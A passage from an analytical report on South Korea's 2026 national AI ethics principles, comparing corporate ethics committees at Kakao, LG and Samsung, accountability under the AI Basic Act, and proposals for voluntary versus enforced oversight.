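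He had some grounds for this fear. In their 2021 strategy, the ministries proposed that companies tell users about high-risk AI, and a similar duty is now Article 31 of the Act. Supporters of disclosure could see the same history as a reason to keep the clause.

The request for information about training data is in the annex, not in either of the two final statements on transparency. Suppliers who use copyrighted works or other protected material to train AI, or in a product, should provide "necessary information" such as the source of the material and how they used it. This is narrower than a general disclosure of training data because it covers only protected material, and the word "necessary" leaves suppliers considerable discretion. They may also cite the annex's advice to take trade secrets into account. Still, Kakao did not get the subject removed, and authors and artists can now cite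 a government text under which developers should reveal their sources. Press reports gave Kim's objection but not the exact wording of the second draft, so it is unclear how much the ministry changed after hearing him.

The other dispute was about *poyongseong*, the Korean word for "inclusiveness" in the title of the third principle. Hong Yoon-hee, who chairs the non-profit Muui, thought the draft was better than earlier texts at treating disabled people and minorities as citizens with rights. But she disliked *poyongseong* because it can suggest that a generous majority does minorities a favour by accepting them. She proposed *pohamseong*, a plainer word for being included, or an explicit reference to accessibility.

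The ministry kept *poyongseong* in the title. The word Hong wanted, "accessibility", appears less prominently in the annex, as the label for the statement that everyone should be able to use AI and share in its benefits. The ministry could easily have put it in the title, because accessibility is one of the three subjects that Article 27 requires the principles to cover. The statement still refers to disabled people and others as "the socially weak", which is close to the attitude she criticised. The practical advice, which is for suppliers to seek the views of people who may have trouble using a product when planning, designing and improving it, is better than the vocabulary.

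### Guidebook, checklists and first adopters

To support the principles, the ministry promised a guidebook with examples, self-checklists for companies, and teaching materials for schools and other groups. It planned to publish the guidebook in the second half of 2026 but had apparently not yet done so by early December. The checklists and teaching materials do not seem to have been released either, and the ministry had not announced a firm date for them.

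The delay matters most to small companies. Kim Hyun-joo of the Korea AI and Software Industry Association said at the debate that they rarely have staff for AI ethics. They mostly ask whether the rules cover their service and how it will be affected, so they need a detailed guide and an online advice service. The 126 items in the annex are of little help with such questions, because the ministries deliberately kept them general enough for every sector and left specific checks to the future checklists.

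Law professor Choi Kyoung-jin warned in Lee Gyu-lee's *Korea sets national principles for AI ethics* (2026) that overly prescriptive principles would lose their practical value because ethical questions differ between systems and industries. He called for codes of conduct for individual services and would leave more of the detail to the private sector. An Se-jun argued in a column on 15 September that separate company standards were not enough and called for a common Korean code specifying what AI systems should and should not do.

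In October, Kakao published its own new ethics principles and a guide to applying them. ZDNet Korea reported that they cover services from planning to operation. Kim Kyung-hoon had said in August that Kakao could use the national principles to re-examine its internal standards. The company may have done so, but according to ZDNet Korea, the reason it gave for writing the new principles was the spread of AI agents.

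The influence of the national text is much clearer at the National Research Foundation, a public body that manages research funding. On 7 September it declared seven AI ethics principles with the same headings as the national text, according to Park Hee-beom (2026), in *NRF Presents Seven AI Ethics Principles for Research Administration*. Under the principles, staff should review AI results carefully, take responsibility for final judgements, and inform researchers when AI plays a part in work that affects them. The foundation said that it did not yet use AI in any of its work and had set the principles for future use. The National Information Society Agency had already certified the foundation in August as an institution that complies with AI ethics.

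## Private ethics committees and the dispute over accountability

Several large Korean companies had AI ethics bodies before Article 28 took effect. Nobody seems to have counted the private ethics committees set up since, and the ministry does not appear to have issued the model guidelines that the article allows. The 2026 principles do not mention the committees, although the Act created them to help organisations follow such principles. Most of the evidence on how these bodies work comes from the companies themselves.

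### Ethics bodies at Kakao, LG and Samsung

In July 2022, Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app, set up a technology ethics committee on which the people who ran the group's technology also reviewed its ethics. The head of Kakao's technology division chaired the committee, and the eight members included the technology chiefs of Kakao Games and Kakao Entertainment, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Establishes Korea's First 'Technology Ethics Committee' to Strengthen Social Responsibility*.

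The committee later became a subcommittee for the whole group. It works with the affiliates' ethics leaders every month, and Kakao has published a yearly report on its work since 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Publishes '2025 Technology Ethics Report'*. Kakao's seven-item checklist, which includes bias and transparency, covers four stages from planning to monitoring after release. It is unclear whether the subcommittee can stop a launch.

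In July 2026 Kakao added a panel of seven outside advisers. *Kakao Launches External Advisory Panel on AI Ethics* (Lee So-hyun, 2026) reports that they include academics, a UNICEF official and Kim Myung-ju, the director of the AI Safety Research Institute. Kakao promised to reflect their advice in its internal policies and to publish the panel's activities. Kim's membership gives the panel expertise, but it could create a conflict of interest if the institute has to evaluate Kakao's systems. Kakao also has a Compliance and Trust Committee, which Digital Today's *Kakao Compliance Trust Committee holds 2026 workshop* (2026) describes as independent. That committee took up technology ethics in June.

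LG AI Research, the LG group's AI laboratory, publishes more about its results. Its AI Ethics Committee consists of internal executives and makes the final decision on ethical issues, so it can presumably stop a project. The laboratory also assesses the ethical impact of its AI projects. Each project team identifies risks and agrees on remedies, each with a person in charge and a deadline. When the project ends, the laboratory checks whether the team has carried out the remedies.

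About 60 projects went through this process in 2025, according to LG AI Research's *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026). The teams found 219 potential risks, 60% of them related to data, and carried out 82% of the remedies. The laboratory said the rest were not carried out mainly because projects had been postponed or the work had been moved to a later phase. The share of risks involving unclear roles and responsibilities rose from 8% to 14%, as more projects involved outside partners.

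These figures are better evidence than a statement of principles, because they suggest that employees look for problems and usually act on them. However, the laboratory did the counting and checking itself. It published totals by type of risk, without naming the projects or reporting whether the committee had stopped any of them. Readers can't tell whether the remaining 18% of remedies concerned trivial or serious matters.

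The laboratory also uses the word "independent" loosely, applying the phrase "independent validation" to a safety benchmark that it wrote itself from its own list of 226 risks. Its model K-EXAONE scored 96.1%, the highest of the four models it compared. The laboratory did bring in outside organisations to attack its models to find weaknesses, which is a more convincing check.

An AI Governance Council oversees AI development at Samsung Electronics. The council is made up of departments such as research and compliance, and it reports important issues to a committee chaired by the chief executive, according to Samsung's *AI Ethics*.

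None of the three companies appears to call its body an Article 28 committee. LG's committee makes the decisions but would not qualify, because it has no outside members. Kakao's outside advisers do not make the decisions, and they would help its subcommittee qualify only if they became members of it.

### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a regulator. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Accountability is external when the forum is outside the actor's own organisation.

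Choi Kyung-suk, a law professor at Ewha Womans University, makes a similar distinction in a paper for a June 2026 bioethics conference, separating the responsibility to respond to a problem from the responsibility to account for it. In Choi's view, developers cannot put off accounting for a problem on the grounds that their system is a "black box". If they do not know why it produced a result, they have to try to find out.

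LG's yearly report provides a partial explanation, but its readers have no right to question the laboratory and no power to impose consequences. A committee that met every condition in Article 28 would have the same weakness, as a hypothetical case shows.

### A hiring tool that disadvantages women

Suppose a software company sells employers a tool that scores job applicants. The company's private ethics committee compares men and women with similar qualifications and finds that the tool recommends 40% of the men for interview but only 25% of the women, largely because it lowers the scores of applicants with gaps in employment.

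Article 28 allows the committee to investigate this as a possible human rights violation, inspect how the company built the tool, train the developers and write a guideline on career breaks. The committee needs the company's data for most of this work, but the article gives it no right to that data. The managers can keep the committee's report to themselves and go on selling the tool. Article 28 does not require them to tell the employers, the applicants or the ministry what the committee found.

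The organization that sets up a committee could also dissolve it. Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outside experts, on 26 March 2019. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had done any real work. In a sense, the employees held Google to account through public pressure, but the council never had a chance to do so.

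The 2026 principles go further than Article 28 on what the company should do. Under the joint ministries' annex, suppliers should check whether a system repeatedly puts particular groups at an unfair disadvantage and correct any problems they confirm. The government should keep investigating discrimination by AI in areas such as work, welfare and finance. This advice suits the case well, but the company can ignore it without penalty.

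The binding part of the Act applies whether or not the company has a committee. The tool influences decisions about jobs, so it is probably high-impact AI and subject to the safeguards in Article 34. If an applicant complains of a violation, the minister can demand documents, which might include the committee's report. The minister can also fine a company that disobeys an order to correct a violation, so this process meets all three parts of Bovens's definition, although the maximum fine is small for a successful software company.

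But the ministry may never have a reason to investigate unless someone at the company or on its committee speaks up, because only they know about the 40% and 25% figures. A rejected applicant sees only her own result. Article 34 also deals mainly with how a company manages risk, so a company with a sensible plan and complete records might satisfy the ministry even if its tool still favoured men.

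Another problem is whom the Act protects. Article 34 requires measures to protect users, but the user of the hiring tool is the employer that bought it, and the applicant is only an "affected person". Lawyers for a Democratic Society and other civic groups criticised this in January 2026, just after the Act and its decree took effect. They pointed out that the protected users would be hospitals, banks and public bodies, not the people affected by their AI. They also considered the exemptions for systems with human involvement a loophole. A private ethics committee does not solve this problem, because Article 28 requires outside members but not members from the groups the AI affects.

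The applicant may do better under other laws. Korea's equal employment law forbids employers to discriminate between men and women in recruitment, so she could act against the employer, though this would not directly stop the software company from selling the tool to others. Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act, which Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* lists among Korea's earlier AI rules, also lets people ask for an explanation of an automated decision and refuse the decision if it significantly affects their rights or duties. These rights cover only fully automated decisions, so they probably do not apply if a recruiter uses the score but makes a real decision.

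Tools that manage people after hiring are a less certain case. An Se-jun reported in August that Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten other Assembly members had proposed expanding the high-impact list to include AI that significantly affects job placement, task allocation and personnel management.

### The comparison with research ethics boards

Korea has a stricter model for ethics committees in medicine and related research. Under the Bioethics and Safety Act, institutions that do research on people or on human biological material must have an institutional review board (IRB). Researchers must submit their plans to the board before they start.

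| | Research ethics board | Private ethics committee |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Compulsory for institutions that do the research covered | Optional |
| Members | At least five, not all of one gender, including an outsider and someone able to judge social and ethical questions | Similar conditions, but no minimum size |
| Review before work starts | Compulsory | Optional |
| Members' own projects | Members may not take part in the review | No rule in Article 28 |
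| Registration | With the health ministry | None |
| Outside evaluation | By the health ministry | None |
| Serious risks | The institution must have the board review them and report the result to the health minister | No duty to report |

The membership conditions in Article 28 are so similar to those in the bioethics law that they may well have come from it. But a research board has authority mainly because a study needs its review before it can begin, and because the health ministry knows that the board exists and evaluates how it works. Membership matters less, since the head of the institution appoints the members and one outsider among five cannot outvote the rest.

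Legislators could not simply copy this arrangement into the AI Basic Act. A research plan is fairly stable, and participants usually know about the study and can refuse to take part. AI companies may update a product every week, and the people it affects may not know that it exists. Compulsory review of every update would be slow, and committees would probably approve most updates without much thought. Registration, periodic evaluation and the duty to report serious risks would be easier to borrow. In the hiring case, a duty to report would have brought the committee's finding to the ministry without a complaint from an applicant.

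The public sector already has some outside evaluation of AI ethics, but the National Research Foundation's certificate is weak evidence about its conduct because the foundation was not yet using AI in its work.

### Voluntary or enforced accountability

At the public debate on 14 August, the ministry defended the voluntary approach. Lee Jin-su, one of its AI policy officials, called law a hard norm and ethics a soft one, according to ZDNet Korea, and said the principles would need regular revision as technology and society changed. Kim Kyung-man, the head of the AI policy office, added that society needs minimum standards everyone can agree on before it makes laws, Money Today reported.

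This view has merit because a committee inside a company can find a fault before release, when no regulator knows that the product exists. The 219 risks LG identified suggest that such reviews do find problems. But ministry official Choi Woo-seok's claim that proper compliance would make further regulation unnecessary depends on companies following the principles, and the ministry has not announced how it will check whether they do. LG's experience also suggests that law and voluntary work support each other. Its laboratory plans to reorganise its assessments by level of risk from 2026, citing the AI Basic Act and the European Union's AI Act.

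Law professor Choi Kyoung-jin regards the principles as a declaration of values. "There are no sanctions for not following them," he told The Korea Times. He would leave the detail to individual industries and companies. An unnamed industry official told the newspaper that the framework had little practical impact because AI developers obviously had to do these things anyway. If the official is right, a sector code that repeats the principles will not achieve much either. It would have to be more specific, for instance about how large a gap between men's and women's scores would require a company to withdraw a hiring tool. Someone would also still need to check compliance with a voluntary code.

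People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy wants some of that checking to happen inside companies. Alongside the procedures for notice and objection, Lee Ji-eun called at the debate for internal audit systems that can assess AI's effects on society independently and objectively. Her audit proposal is more demanding than Article 28, which does not mention independence. However, internal auditors still depend on the company for their pay and their data. They would need a guaranteed right to see data, and the company would probably need a duty to report serious findings to someone outside it.

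At the debate, the Korea AI and Software Industry Association (KOSA) raised the shortage of ethics staff at small companies. This shortage is a good argument against requiring every start-up to have its own committee, but a weaker one against outside review. The Bioethics and Safety Act lets institutions use a shared public board by agreement instead of running their own. An industry association could offer something similar to small AI companies, though it would have to avoid judging its own members too leniently.

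Kakao's Kim Kyung-hoon proposed a system that links the ethics principles with self-checklists, public debate and impact assessments. Companies would share the problems they find in practice, and the government would use them to revise the principles. This would make more information public than the present arrangement does, and other companies could learn from it. But a company could still choose which problems to share. The maker of the hiring tool would have little reason to volunteer its 40% and 25% figures unless the impact assessment was compulsory or someone else could publish the results.

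In *AX Self-Regulation Must Be the Main Form of Regulation, Not an Ornament*, the lawyer Lee Sang-jik (2026) supports co-regulation, which comes closer to Bovens's definition. The government would set standards and supervise compliance, self-regulatory bodies would check companies and watch for new risks, and companies would carry the ethical responsibility for their products. Lee accepts that legislation is slow and that officials often know less about the technology than companies do. He argues that self-regulation is meant to find and control risks that the law misses, not to reduce the amount of regulation.

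Lee's proposal needs a capable supervisor, however, and he acknowledges that an understaffed government can fail to balance promoting an industry with regulating it. This is a particular risk for the Ministry of Science and ICT, which does both.

Others want to give rights directly to the people affected. The digital rights network APC published a report with the Korean group Jinbonet that called for safeguards on AI in welfare, including fraud detection systems. At an administrative law society's event on 1 September 2026, speakers argued that public bodies should be able to explain decisions made with AI and that people should be able to object, according to ETNews. Two days later, ZDNet Korea reported a bill by Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party and eleven other members. It would let people demand an explanation or a review of AI decisions in public services, such as the refusal of a welfare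 payment, whether or not the agency had an ethics committee. The bill focuses on public services, so it would probably not help a job applicant rejected by a private employer.
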